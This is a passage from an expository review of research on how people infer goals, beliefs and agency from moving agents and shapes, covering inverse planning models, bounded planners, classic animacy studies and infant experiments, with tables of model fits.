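| MotionHeuristic | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

TrueBelief's failure on beliefs shows that participants did not simply report what was really in the far spot. TrueBelief also does worse on desires, because a student who knew that M was absent would have no reason to look for it. In an earlier analysis of the first experiment, Baker tried a model whose agent has beliefs but never updates them. Its correlations were only 0.61 for desires and 0.39 for beliefs.

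The full model fits worst on beliefs, where the cue-based model, MotionHeuristic, does practically as well. Baker and colleagues reply that MotionHeuristic's belief predictions fall into two clumps and miss the variation within each. They also had to fit ten weights for MotionHeuristic to the ratings in the first experiment and another 48 in the second, whereas the full model applies the same principles to both. This is a good argument for the full model as a general theory, but in these scenes someone could still predict the average belief ratings about as well without representing beliefs.

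Baker explains the weaker fit by arguing that actions reveal desires more directly than beliefs. A hand reaching for a glass shows that the person wants the glass, but no movement shows as plainly what the person thinks is in it. Similarly, in the last row of the table of paths, a student who goes on to L certainly prefers L to K but may have been expecting either L or M. The 2017 model also predicted that belief ratings would depend more on the exact layout of the scene than desire ratings would, and they did.

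The high correlation for desires is less impressive than it looks, because it mostly reflects differences between types of scene. The 73 scenes fall into seven types, such as "looks, then returns", and desire ratings hardly varied within a type. Once the researchers controlled for type, the model's predictions for individual scenes had almost no relation to the desire ratings (a partial correlation of 0.07). For beliefs, the partial correlation was 0.28, so the model did explain some of the variation within types.

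The analysis leaves out five of the 78 scenes because they made no sense under the model. In these, the student takes the longer way round the building, which is inefficient whatever the student believes or wants. Baker's earlier analysis kept those scenes, which produced most of its largest errors, but dropped the clips that stopped partway, which had confused many participants. Its correlations were almost the same, at 0.90 and 0.76, so neither choice changes the overall result much. But because the 2017 analysis leaves out inefficient paths, its figures describe how people interpret behaviour already known to have a rational explanation.

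People may not always make such inferences. Quillien and Taylor-Davies (2025), in *Factive mindreading reflects the optimal use of limited cognitive resources*, argue that an observer can often keep track of which facts another agent knows without modelling everything the agent believes. Such an observer would note that the student doesn't know what is in the far spot. That explains why the student goes to look, but not why finding L is disappointing. Participants in the food-truck experiment were asked directly what the student expected to find, so the results can't show how often people would consider this unprompted.

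The ratings also can't be checked for accuracy, because the researchers drew the paths and no real student had a favourite truck. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, reuse the 78 scenes to test a system in which a language model writes the planning problem from the experiment's instructions. They say that such questions have no ground-truth answer, and they score the system by how similar its judgements are to people's. They also note that the published data contain only average ratings. It is therefore unclear, as it was with the 2009 experiments, whether inverse planning describes individuals.

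### Chasing and fleeing

So far the agents have had goals that don't move. When one agent pursues another, its best move depends on what the other will do. *Theory-based Social Goal Inference* (Baker, Goodman and Tenenbaum, 2008), later a chapter of Baker's thesis, models the two simplest social goals, approaching and avoiding. An approaching agent loses reward in proportion to its distance from the other agent, measured along the shortest open route, and an avoiding agent gains reward in the same proportion. Both also lose some reward with each move.

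The researchers built two planning models. In *L1*, each agent expects the other to move at random. In *L2*, each agent assumes the other is an L1 agent with a goal and plans its own moves in response. The two cue-based alternatives, *H1* and *H2*, classify a move only by whether it immediately brings the agents closer together or further apart. H2 measures this distance around walls, while H1 ignores them.

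Twenty people watched a red and a green dot on a grid divided by a wall. As in the later alien mazes, a cover story described the dots as intelligent aliens, so the experiment did not test whether pursuit makes a shape seem alive. For each dot, participants chose "approaching", "avoiding" or "can't tell". The researchers combined four patterns of movement with seven contexts and showed each combination upright and upside down, making 56 clips.

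The most useful comparisons keep the movement the same and change the position of a gap in the wall. When Red moves towards Green with a gap just behind Red, people say that Red is approaching, presumably because a fleeing Red would have left through the gap. Without that gap, they are unsure, since heading towards Green could be part of an escape. L2's output changes in the same way, but H2's output is the same wherever the gap is, because the distance between the dots follows the same pattern each time.

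This is good evidence that people consider which routes are open to an agent. It is less clear how closely the model matches people's judgments, because the researchers present the results as graphs without an overall correlation. L1 and L2 made similar predictions, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that both account for the judgments. The experiment therefore gives no reason to think that participants reasoned about what each alien thought the other wanted.

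### Helping and hindering

Helping is harder to define by movement. One agent can help another by pushing it along, by clearing its path or by stepping aside, and the same push can help or hinder depending on where the other wants to go. Ullman, Baker and colleagues (2009), in *Help or Hinder*, define it by reward instead:

reward of the helper = ρ × expected reward of the other agent − cost of the helper's own move

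A positive ρ makes the agent a helper, and a negative ρ makes it a hinderer. The larger the magnitude of ρ, the more effort the agent will make to help or hinder. To calculate the other agent's expected reward, the helper needs its own model of how that agent plans. An observer inverts the model of both agents to infer one agent's goal, and the other's attitude to that goal, from their movements.

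Twenty adults watched videos of a large and a small agent in a maze with a flower and a tree. The small agent wanted one of these objects, and about 40% of its moves failed. The large agent's moves never failed, and it could push the small agent and, in videos that had one, a boulder. Participants said whether the large agent wanted the flower or the tree, or was helping or hindering the small one. The researchers stopped each of the 24 videos at four points, making 96 clips, and weighted the answers by participants' confidence.

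The cue-based rival used ten measurements, such as the distance from each object and how it had just changed, with weights fitted to people's answers. The correlations were:

| Judgment | Inverse planning | Cue-based model |
|---|---|---|
| All four goals | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Flower | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Tree | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Helping | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Hindering | 0.81 | 0.66 |

The cue-based model is better at recognizing that the agent wants an object, because heading towards the object is a good cue. It can also tell that an agent has some social goal, but often not whether that goal is to help or to hinder. It also transfers badly between videos with and without a boulder. Its correlation was 0.42 when its weights were fitted to videos without a boulder and tested on videos with one, and 0.36 the other way round. The researchers did some tuning of the inverse planning model too, choosing its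 range of reward settings to suit the videos.

By the end of the videos, people and the inverse planning model agreed on the most likely goal in 23 of 24 cases, though they sometimes disagreed earlier. In one scene, the small agent is already close to the flower, and the large agent pushes it one step before going off to the tree. People see this as helping. The model doesn't classify it that way, because the small agent hardly needed the push and the large one could have saved itself the effort. Ullman and colleagues also note that people often help someone whose attempt will probably fail, but an agent in their model helps only if there is some chance of success. In both cases, people seem to give some weight to the gesture itself, while the model counts what the help achieves.

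The researchers were partly motivated by a 2007 finding that infants prefer helpers to hinderers, which suggested that these inferences develop early. That finding is now less certain. *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?* (Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone, 2020) found that 16 of 32 infants reached for the helper. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers But Do Not Reliably Evaluate Inconsistent Actors* lists several other failed replications, but did find a preference when it measured where infants looked. The model's fit to adults' judgments doesn't depend on whether infants prefer helpers.

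### A stronger cue-based rival

The early cue-based models were crude, so they were easy to outperform. Malik and Isik (2023) built a better one, *SocialGNN*, in *Relational visual representations underlie human social interaction recognition*. This neural network receives the position, speed and size of each agent and object in every frame, and information about which ones are touching, but it does not represent goals. Its task was to predict whether people would call two animated agents friendly, neutral or adversarial.

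SocialGNN did better than an inverse planning model on a standard set of 400 videos. The planning model did better on 100 videos with new layouts and goals, though it needed thousands of times as much computing power. SocialGNN was trained on human ratings, an advantage the planning model lacked. Each model also explained part of the human ratings that the other missed, so people may well use both visual patterns and reasoning about goals. *Bottom-up and generative computations uniquely explain neural responses across the social brain* (Malik, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports similar evidence from brain scans of 25 people, in which each model accounted for distinct parts of the activity in two regions involved in social judgment. An exploratory analysis suggested that the match with SocialGNN peaks earlier in a video and the match with inverse planning builds up later.

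Unlike the food-truck scenes, these videos came from a simulator that gave each agent a goal, so researchers can compare people's answers with those goals. In 296 of the 500 videos the goals were neutral, but for 200 of those the most common human answer was "friendly" or "adversarial". These answers aren't simply mistakes, because the question was about the agents' relationship, and two agents that each have the goal of taking the same ball to the same place will look as though they are cooperating. Still, if a model matched people perfectly, its answers would often differ from the assigned goals.

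### False beliefs and measures of goal-directedness

The student's walk past K and back is a problem for any measure of goal-directedness that assumes the agent has full information. Suppose the detour takes three steps out and three back, and at each step the best of three options has a probability of 0.8 and the others 0.1 each, as at the junction of the T-shaped maze. A student who knew where the trucks were would have to make three mistakes to take this path, whether the favourite was K or L, so the probability of the six steps is about 1 in 2,000. A student who moved at random would take them with a probability of 1 in 729, so the path favours the hypothesis that the student had no goal by nearly 3 to 1.

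If the student wanted M and expected to find it behind the building, all six steps were the best available. Their probability is about 0.26, which favours a goal by 190 to 1. That figure overstates the evidence, because it assumes a belief and a desire chosen after seeing the path. If the observer spreads the prior evenly over the 18 combinations and counts only the one that fits, the odds are still more than 10 to 1 in favour of a goal. *Who Knows What* (2026) describes models that infer beliefs and desires together as particularly relevant to cases like this, where an action is rational given a false belief.

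Allowing for false beliefs also makes it easier to attribute a goal to anything, since a strange enough belief can justify almost any path. The food-truck model avoids this by limiting which beliefs the student can have. The student can be wrong only about which trucks are in which spots, and has to update on whatever comes into view, so the five paths that take the long way round still have no rational explanation. The researchers could set these limits because they had designed the campus and decided what the student could see. To score an animal or a computer program in the same way, we would first have to find out what information it has.

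## Agents that plan badly: inferring goals from mistakes

The student in the food-truck scenes took a detour because of a false belief. People also make mistakes when they know all the facts but don't think far enough ahead, like someone who shuts the front door and then remembers the keys on the kitchen table. The softmax rule describes such mistakes badly because it treats each one as a separate random slip by an agent that knows the exact value of every action.

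### A key spent on the wrong door

In this maze, the dot starts at S with one key. Each key (k) works once, and opening a locked door (#) takes one move. The possible goals are the gems R and B.

```
k k # . . S . . # . # B
          .
          .
          R
```

A dot that wants B should go left, open the door there, pick up the two keys behind it, and come back to open both doors on the right. Instead, the dot takes two steps right and uses its only key on the first door it reaches, so it can never get to B. Most people would probably say it wanted B but didn't think ahead.

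An observer who relies on the softmax rule reaches the opposite conclusion. The two steps right are slips of the same size whichever gem the dot wants, so they don't favour either goal. But if the goal is B, opening that door makes the remaining cost infinite, so the action has a probability of zero. If the goal is R, opening the door is one more slip, and at β = 1.04 the three slips together have a probability of about 1 in 345. Because this is above zero, the observer becomes certain that the dot wants R.

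Suppose that some dots plan only a few steps ahead and head for whatever looks close to their goal. A single short-sighted plan then explains all three moves. Even if a dot that wants B has only a 5% chance of planning this way, the odds are 17 to 1 in favour of B.

Whether an observer attributes agency also depends on which mistakes the observer allows for. A dot moving at random has a 1 in 12 chance of making these three moves, far higher than the softmax rule gives for either goal. A measure of goal-directedness that uses the softmax rule would therefore count this path as evidence against a goal. Once the measure allows for short-sighted plans, B explains the path better than random movement does only if the probability of such a plan is above 1 in 12, and the measure's designer has to choose that probability.

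### Agents with a limited search

In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) replace the perfect planner with one that explores a limited number of possible states, carries out the partial plan it has found, and searches again when that plan runs out or something unexpected happens. The limit varies randomly from one search to the next, and averaged 38 states in the main tests.

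The search is a version of A\*, a standard method that explores the most promising states first. It ranks them by

f(state) = cost of getting there + estimated cost from there to the goal

The estimate can be crude. In the mazes, it is a distance that ignores locked doors, so the agent may waste a key. The agent picks the next state to explore with probability proportional to exp(−f/γ), where γ sets how noisy the search is. The softmax rule now applies to the agent's planning instead of its actions. The agent then follows its plan, so a mistake in the plan affects several moves in a row.

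An observer of such an agent has to infer its plan as well as its goal, and there are far too many possible plans to list. The researchers' algorithm, *Sequential Inverse Plan Search* (SIPS), works with a sample of hypotheses, each made up of one goal and one partial plan:

1. Draw a set of goals from the goal prior, for example 30 draws when there are three possible goals. Give them equal weight and no plan yet.
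2. When the agent moves, check whether the plan in each hypothesis already covers this moment. If it doesn't, run a limited search to extend it.
3. Multiply the weight of each hypothesis by the probability of the new observation under its plan. The formula allows for small errors of observation, so a near miss doesn't reduce the weight to zero.
4. If a few hypotheses have nearly all the weight, copy those and drop the weak ones.
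5. Try changing the hypotheses that remain, either by switching to a goal near the agent's current state or by replanning from about the point where the predicted path went wrong. Accept or reject each change by a rule that favours better explanations.
6. Add up the weights for each goal to get its probability, and return to step 2.

SIPS takes much less computation than the softmax rule, which requires an observer to have the value of every action for every goal before the agent moves. SIPS does new planning only when a hypothesis reaches the end of its plan.

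### Comparison with inverse reinforcement learning

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared SIPS with Bayesian IRL, which applies Bayes' rule to a softmax agent, in four domains. In Taxi, a taxi carries a passenger across a small grid. In Doors, Keys & Gems, an agent looks for one of three gems in mazes like the one above. In Block Words, an agent stacks lettered blocks to spell one of five words. In Intrusion Detection, which has about 10³⁰ possible states, an attacker intends one of 20 sets of attacks on up to ten servers.

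Ordinary Bayesian IRL could not finish its calculations in the larger domains, so the researchers added an "oracle" version that was given the states the agents would visit. The table gives the share of cases in which each method ranked the right goal highest three-quarters of the way through, and the average computing time per step.

| Domain | SIPS | Bayesian IRL | Oracle IRL | SIPS, seconds | Bayesian IRL, seconds |
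|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 2.6 | 0.2 |
| Doors, Keys & Gems | 0.74 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.9 | 154 |
| Block Words | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.96 | 4.2 | 64 |
| Intrusion Detection | 0.87 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 28 | 1,069 |

SIPS is much faster in every domain except the smallest, but the accuracy figures are weak evidence against the softmax rule. In Doors, Keys & Gems and Intrusion Detection, ordinary IRL did no better than guessing because it ran out of computation. The oracle version of IRL makes the same softmax assumption and ranked the right goal first more often than SIPS in all four domains, although SIPS usually gave the right goal a higher probability. The test also favored SIPS, because the non-optimal paths came from the kind of agent it assumes. On paths produced by five people, SIPS ranked the right goal first 79% of the time in Doors, Keys & Gems and 73% in Block Words.

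The evidence against the softmax rule comes from paths with serious mistakes. In one, the agent opens a door, then turns back for a second key that it needs to reach the blue gem. When it turned back, people changed their guess to the blue gem. The oracle version continued to give the yellow gem a high probability, because under the softmax rule an agent is quite likely to undo a step by accident. In another path, the agent wastes its only key on the way to the blue gem. SIPS inferred that the goal was the blue gem, while the oracle version inferred the red one.

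In a pilot study, eight people judged ten such paths, six of which involved mistaken or failed plans. Their average judgments correlated with SIPS at 0.89 and with the oracle version at 0.51. The difference is large, but the sample is very small.

### Mistaken goals, plans and actions

The group followed this up with larger experiments. In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, Alanqary and colleagues (2021) extended the model to allow mistakes at three levels. An agent can briefly confuse its goal with a similar one, as when it spells "paer" instead of "pear". It can fail to plan far enough ahead. It can also carry out a good plan clumsily, for instance by dropping a block in the wrong place.

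The researchers designed 16 paths for the gem mazes and 16 for Block Words, some without mistakes and others with a particular kind of mistake. The animations paused at several points so that participants could choose the most likely goal or goals, and participants earned more money for putting more probability on the right one. After exclusions, there were 18 participants in the first experiment and 27 in the second. The full model correlated with participants' average judgments at 0.87 in the first experiment and 0.86 in the second, higher than the softmax model in both.

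In one maze, the agent opened the first door towards the red gem without collecting the other keys it needed. People judged that red was its goal as soon as it opened the door, even though they could see that it would never get there. The softmax model's estimate shifted towards yellow, the only gem the agent could still reach. When another agent spelled "paer", people recognised a misspelling of "pear", while the softmax model gave more weight to goals such as "reap", which takes fewer moves to reach from "paer".

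In the gem mazes, the softmax model did slightly better than the full model when the agent took only a few false steps. In Block Words, the softmax model also did well on short-sighted plans, probably because the agent only had to undo one or two actions. Modeling bounded planning therefore seems to matter most when a mistake lasts for many steps or can't be undone, and the 2009 mazes had few such mistakes.

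In the gem mazes, the softmax model fitted best with β at 0.125, the lowest value the researchers tried. At that value, an agent is only about 1.3 times as likely to choose the best move as one that wastes two moves. The model presumably fitted best with such a nearly random agent because higher values of β made the deliberate moves in a bad plan too improbable. A low fitted β may therefore reflect bad planning rather than random action.

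People can apparently allow for a mistake without being able to describe it. At the end of the experiment, the researchers asked whether the last two agents had made any mistakes. Participants noticed 81% of the mistakes in the gem mazes and 70% in Block Words, and reported none when there weren't any. But in Block Words they correctly identified the mistaken actions only 20% of the time.

Researchers could also try to learn an agent's limitations from its behaviour. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) does this for simulated drivers who overlook objects such as traffic cones. The method used the driving of 1,000 agents to estimate how strongly each of three biases, specified in advance, affected them. Ordinary IRL is not guaranteed to recover decisions that depend on limited attention.

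### Observers who take shortcuts

The observer may have trouble planning too, which is why Nakahashi and Yamada gave their model a preference for predictable plans. Full inverse planning calculates the likelihood by adding up over plans:

P(actions | goal) = Σ P(actions | plan) × P(plan | goal)

Their alternative replaces the first term with P(plan | actions), the probability of a plan given the steps so far. They calculate it from how much of the plan is left, so plans the agent could finish soon get a higher probability. The researchers offer this as an account of a busy observer. It would be an odd account of the agent, which would have to fit its plan to actions it had already taken.

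This change improved the fit to average ratings in their nine tasks. Full inverse planning fit less well when there were more kinds of part still to collect (a correlation of −0.71), while the alternative's fit hardly depended on that number. Some people showed little or no preference for predictable plans, and full inverse planning described a few of them better. When the researchers set the strength of the preference separately for each person, the alternative's average individual correlation was 0.738, against 0.513 for full inverse planning, which had no such adjustment.

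Another shortcut is to consider only a few goals. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* tested this with 100 people in its word-guessing task, which had between 145 and 807 possible words depending on the blocks. The model generates a few words that complete the letters already stacked, then uses inverse planning to remove the ones that no longer make sense. If the blocks spell "ink", "pink" is a natural guess until the agent puts a T on top of the P.

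The researchers measured how far the model's guesses overlapped with people's, on a scale from 0 to 1. The best version kept just two guesses at a time:

| Compared with people's guesses | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Two guesses, checked by inverse planning | 0.35 |
| Exact Bayesian inference over all words | 0.31 |
| Completing words without inverse planning | 0.30–0.32 |
| Other people's guesses | 0.44 |

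The improvement over exact inference is only about a third of what it would take to match how well people agree with each other. Still, word completion without inverse planning did clearly worse when the agent's moves had ruled out an obvious guess, so people seem to use both word completion and inverse planning. People also held on to misleading early guesses for longer than versions of the model with more guesses did. Giving the modelled agent a more sophisticated search made the fit slightly worse, which suggests that people don't imagine other people's planning in much detail.

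In Zhang and colleagues' Sokoban study, a planner that searches a little, moves and searches again matched people's judgments much better than one that works out the best complete plan in advance. Part of that gap comes from the design, because in two of the three types of map the researchers chose moves that gave no information about the goal under the optimal planner. The limited planner also did about as well as a model that used participants' own recorded moves, which is more impressive. However, it took too long to give up on impossible puzzles, stopping after about 36 steps, whereas people stopped after about 15 on average.

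### Beyond grid worlds

The idea of inverse planning has held up well in more complicated settings, but each time researchers have had to add something to the planner from the 2009 mazes.

A model of how people interpret plans involving real objects also needs physics. In *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans*, Shah and colleagues (2026) asked 60 people which arrangement of building blocks someone was aiming for, or which first move would lead to a given arrangement. Sometimes the clever move is to pull out a lower block and let the others drop into place. The predictions of a planner that could simulate falling blocks had a correlation of 0.88 with people's average judgments. The same planner without physics did significantly worse, as did simple rules specified in advance, such as choosing the arrangement that required the blocks to move the least. People also took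 longer to answer when the full model's predictions were more evenly split between the two options.

This model finds every plan its rules allow, with no limit on the agent's search, and gives more efficient plans a higher probability. That may be close enough to what people do with only five blocks, so a good fit here doesn't contradict the evidence for bounded planning in longer tasks.

*Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics* (Ying, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used 100 animations of two agents that could push, carry and fight over objects. There were 36 possible goals, and each of the 200 participants judged ten videos. Inverse planning with a physics simulator had a correlation of 0.82 with people's judgments about goals, compared with less than 0.6 for a version without physics. The average judgments of two groups of participants had a correlation of 0.92 with each other, so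 the model did not capture everything that people's judgments had in common. It had most trouble when two agents wanted to take the same object to different places. People identified the goals in 76% of those cases and the model in 59%, often because it inferred that one agent only wanted to obstruct the other. The researchers add that the model needs far too many simulations to be a realistic account of how people judge such scenes at a glance, and that people may often use simple heuristics instead.

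*Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) reports that when people act together, a model must represent their relationship to explain what observers infer about their goals and costs. Most standard tests leave out relationships, even for activities that people often do together, such as getting food.

Several of these studies also gave their tasks to language models. Ying and colleagues tested o3, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on the food-truck scenes and on gem mazes with new rules, such as needing two keys for each door. Participants and models received the same pictures and instructions. Their own system, which combines Gemini with inverse planning, matched human judgments better than the models did in every domain. The fit was worse when Gemini also did the final inference, so its difficulties went beyond reading the picture. Inverse planning also matched people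 better than ChatGPT v5 did on the building blocks, and better than Gemini 2.5 Pro did on the animations.

Newer models have replaced all of these, so the comparisons don't show what current language models can do. But they suggest that fluency and general knowledge were not enough to reproduce people's judgments. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) combines language models with inverse planning, but uses an optimal Bayesian observer as its standard. The experiments with mistaken plans give reason to doubt that such an observer would always agree with people.

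These researchers used human ratings to tell when a planner was missing something and what to add. Anyone scoring an unfamiliar system may not have such ratings to work from. A softmax planner that fits people well in a small maze could still lead to wrong inferences about a system that plans badly, since a failed attempt may reflect a lack of ability rather than the lack of a goal.

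## Judging whether a moving shape has a goal at all

In nearly all the experiments so far, participants knew that they were watching an agent. The cover story in the 2009 study was about aliens, and later studies showed students buying lunch or hands moving blocks. A measure of agency has to work without that information, so it is better to check it against studies in which people saw something move and had to decide for themselves what it was. Many of these studies come from research on perception and are older than inverse planning.

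### A film of two triangles and a disc

In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), Heider and Simmel showed 34 undergraduates a film of about two and a half minutes. A large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move in and around a rectangle with a flap that opens and shuts like a door. They asked the students only to "write down what happened in the picture". One student described the film almost entirely in geometric terms, though she called the large triangle "he" at one point. The other 33 described the shapes as living things, usually people but in two cases birds, and 19 told a connected story. In a typical story, two men fight over a woman, who hides from them in a room.

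Heider and Simmel's finding is weaker evidence about agency attribution than its fame suggests. They moved the cardboard shapes by hand through twelve scenes and had no film of aimless movement for comparison. We therefore know how often people saw agents in a film full of apparent fights and chases, but not how often they would have seen agents in shapes that merely drifted. It is also easier to describe the shapes as if they were people. Heider and Simmel did this in parts of their own list of scenes, because a purely geometric description would have been too complicated. A student could have written that the triangle chased the disc for the same reason, without believing that the triangle wanted anything.

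The closest thing to a control was showing the same film backwards to 44 other students. All but two still described human actions, but their stories varied much more. In one, the large triangle is a prisoner whom the disc has come to kill, and in another it is a father arguing with the mother about their child. When a further 36 students watched the film forwards and answered questions about it, 35 called the large triangle aggressive or something similar. Reversing the film therefore seems to have reduced agreement about the shapes' goals without stopping students from seeing the shapes as agents. However, both groups were asked what kind of person each shape was, so the questions already implied that the shapes were agents.

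Modern models of such films are also often built on the assumption that the shapes have goals. Ying and colleagues used animations in the style of the 1944 film to test inverse planning with physics. Each hypothesis in their model specifies the goals, strengths and relationship of two agents. None of the hypotheses describes a shape that is only drifting, so the model would infer goals for any two shapes it was given.

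### How little movement it takes

A single moving shape can look alive, even without a story. In 2000, Patrice Tremoulet and Jacob Feldman showed adults one object that changed speed and direction as it crossed an empty background. Larger changes made the object look more alive, especially if its long axis stayed in line with its path. *When shapes are more than shapes*, a review, attributes such effects to self-propulsion. An object that speeds up or turns with nothing touching it seems to have its own source of energy. An object that keeps a steady course, or changes direction because it hits something, usually doesn't look alive. *Speed and direction changes induce the perception of animacy in 7-month-old infants* reports that these cues work in the first year of life.

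Tremoulet and Feldman, in *The influence of spatial context and the role of intentionality* (2006), tested whether a moving object looks alive because it seems to have a goal. They added a stationary object to the display. Depending on where it stood, the moving object might seem to turn towards prey, turn away from a predator or avoid an obstacle. The addition raised ratings of animacy, particularly when there was something to head for. But *Perceiving animacy from kinematics* describes the effect as small, so most of the impression must have come from the motion itself. Inverse planning over destinations can't account for that part, because a dot on an empty screen has no destination to plan for.

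Kawabe (2025), in *Implied object direction from eye location enhances animacy ratings*, found that the position of a shape's eyes, which suggests which way it is facing, could make the shape seem more alive without making it easier to tell that it was chasing something. A researcher who tested a measure of goal-directedness against ratings of how alive shapes seem might therefore score the measure lower for ignoring eyes.

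There is no single human threshold to check a measure of agency against. Varrier and colleagues (2025) gradually varied the motion of simple shapes and plotted how each person's impression of a social interaction changed. The curves were stable for each person but differed between people, so an average curve may not describe any individual.

### Finding the chase

Animacy ratings have no right answer, but an experimenter can program one shape to pursue another and test whether people notice. Gao, Newman and Scholl did this in 2009 with a "wolf" shape that pursued a "sheep" shape among moving distractors. They varied the *chasing subtlety*, the largest angle by which the wolf can stray from the straight line to the sheep. At 0° the wolf always heads straight for the sheep, and at 180° it moves at random. People readily noticed nearly direct pursuit but had trouble noticing subtler pursuit,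 even though the wolf was still following the sheep.

Simple geometry shows how much information they were missing. Suppose the sheep is far away and the wolf repeatedly picks a random direction within the limit set by its subtlety. The middle column gives the average share of the wolf's speed that takes it towards the sheep. The last column gives the odds in favour of a chase over random movement from each new direction within the limit.

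| Chasing subtlety | Speed towards the sheep | Odds from each new direction |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 95% | 6 to 1 |
| 60° | 83% | 3 to 1 |
| 90° | 64% | 2 to 1 |
| 180° | 0% | 1 to 1 |

Even at 90°, ten changes of direction would favour a chase by about 1,000 to 1, but only for an observer who knows the limit and watches the right pair of shapes. There are 30 possible combinations of wolf and sheep with six shapes on the screen, and 132 with twelve.

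People can't watch every moving shape at once. In *Linking perceptual animacy to attention*, each extra shape slowed the search for a chase twice as much as it slowed the search for two objects of the same colour. The researchers concluded that a chase doesn't pop out of a display, and that people have to search for it with some effort. *Testing model predictions for a chase detection task* builds on this work, varying chasing subtlety to test the predictions of a model based on attention.

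People may fail to report a goal because they didn't notice it. If a formula detects pursuit in a crowded scene and human observers don't, that doesn't necessarily mean the observers use a different standard for what counts as an agent. A researcher could check by pointing to the two shapes and asking again.

### Infants and the cost of a jump

Infants can't be influenced by a cover story, so they are useful for finding out what expectations people bring to such scenes. The nine-month-olds who looked longer when a circle kept jumping after its obstacle was gone seemed to expect it to stop jumping once it no longer needed to. Gergely and colleagues introduced this kind of experiment in 1995, with twelve-month-olds.

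Liu and Spelke (2017), in *Six-month-old infants expect agents to minimize the cost of their actions*, point out simpler explanations. Infants might have a rule that agents go straight when nothing is in the way, with no idea of cost. They might assume that an agent that has been efficient so far will stay efficient. Or they might learn during the experiment that this particular agent jumps just high enough to clear whatever is in front of it.

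To test the first explanation, Liu and Spelke showed 20 six-month-olds a red ball jumping over barriers of various heights to reach a blue cone, each time only as high as necessary. Then a much lower barrier fell in its path, and the ball cleared it with either a new, low jump or one of its earlier high jumps. Neither path was straight, so a rule about straight paths would not favor either. The infants looked at the high jump for an average of 16.2 seconds and at the low jump for 11.4 seconds, although the high jump was more familiar.

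In another experiment, the ball first made high jumps with no barrier in its way. Infants still expected the lower jump when a barrier appeared, so they can't have learned to expect efficiency by watching the ball. This is good evidence that six-month-olds treat effort as a matter of degree, as it is represented in inverse planning.

The infant experiments mainly show what infants expect an agent to do, and are less informative about how infants decide that something is an agent. The ball had eyes and a smile and moved by itself, so infants had good reason to take it for an agent. According to Baker and colleagues, earlier studies suggest that infants will adopt the teleological stance towards an unfamiliar object because of either how it acts or how it looks. A formula that takes only a path as its input can use evidence of how the object acts, but not of how it looks.

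### When the movement is the goal

Even if efficient movement is a sign of a goal, inefficient movement isn't necessarily a sign that there is none. People watching a dancer can't work out where the dancer is trying to get to, but they don't think the dancer is moving by accident.

Schachner and Carey (2013), in *Reasoning about 'irrational' actions*, studied such cases with a cartoon character called Tim, who jumps, slides to the left and back, jumps, slides to the right and back, and then goes left again. Of the 128 adults who saw this online, 26 saw it in a scene with coloured balls and boxes, and all 26 said Tim was sorting the balls. The other 102 saw the same movements in an empty space. Of these, 49% said Tim just intended to make the movements, for example to jump and slide. Another 32% imagined an outside goal, such as reaching something overhead, and only two people said Tim had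 no intention.

Among people who watched the empty scene, 84% of those who thought the movement was the goal expected the pattern to continue, compared with 58% of those who thought of an outside goal.

Perhaps some participants described the movement because they couldn't think of anything else to write. As a check, participants in the second experiment also had to say what Tim was keeping secret. Nobody named the movements, and most people said they didn't know or that there was no secret. In the same experiment, one group saw Tim asleep while a machine pushed him along the same path. None of those 30 people took the movement to be his goal, compared with 14 of the 30 who saw him move by himself.

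The third experiment separated inefficiency from repetition. Tim held a star and hopped towards a box with a star on it. None of the 30 people who saw only this thought that hopping was the goal. When he then hopped away again, a third of viewers did. With up to three more sets of hops back and forth, the share stayed between 33% and 43%. So people were more likely to see the movement itself as the goal once it no longer made sense as a way to reach the box, and further repetition did little to strengthen that impression.

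Schachner and Carey wanted to study how people explain actions they already consider intentional, so they made Tim look like an agent by giving him eyes and a human name, and they asked participants about his intention. Their results show that people don't stop attributing a goal to an agent just because its movement leads nowhere. Because Tim already looked like an agent, the results don't show that a pattern of pointless movement is enough to make something look like one.

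Under a formula that considers only destinations, some paths count as evidence against a goal. Suppose the dot in the T-shaped maze makes three rounds, each one step left from the junction and back, then one step right and back. With β at 1.04, each round has a probability of 0.8% whether the dot wants A or B, and 2.8% if it moves at random. After three rounds, the path favours random movement over a fixed goal by 43 to 1. If the dot could choose a new destination after every step, the path would instead favour a goal by 6 to 1, but this would describe the dot as repeatedly changing its mind. Someone who thought the dot was alive would more likely say that it was pacing or dancing.

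Schachner and Carey give a Bayesian explanation of why people don't always see movement as its own goal, as it is in dance. An agent could intend any of a huge number of movements, so each one has a very low prior probability. There are far fewer plausible destinations, so when a path leads efficiently to one of them, reaching it is the better explanation. They compare this to a computer that prints either only even numbers or only powers of two. If it prints 16 and 64, both rules fit, but powers of two are more likely because the even-number rule allows many more numbers.

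### A model with two levels

Baker and colleagues proposed in 2009 to handle agency attribution with a *hierarchical Bayesian model*, which makes inferences at more than one level of generality at once. The upper level chooses between kinds of explanation: the thing is an intentional agent, it is animate but not acting intentionally, or it is inanimate. The lower level chooses a specific explanation within each kind, such as a particular goal. The probability of each kind depends on how well all its specific explanations do together:

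P(kind | motion) ∝ P(kind) × Σ P(motion | explanation) × P(explanation | kind)

The sum runs over the explanations of that kind. A kind that can explain anything has to divide its probability among many explanations, so it gives the observed motion a lower probability than a kind that predicts that motion more specifically.

Here is a small version for the T-shaped maze. An intentional dot wants A or B, with equal probability. An animate dot with no goal wanders at random. An inanimate dot slides off along one of the three corridors and can't turn back. If the three kinds start out equally likely, then, for a dot starting at the junction:

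| Path | Intentional | Animate, no goal | Inanimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| straight to A | 41% | 3% | 55% |
| two steps left, back, then all the way to B | 72% | 28% | 0% |
| left, back, right and back, three times | 2% | 98% | 0% |

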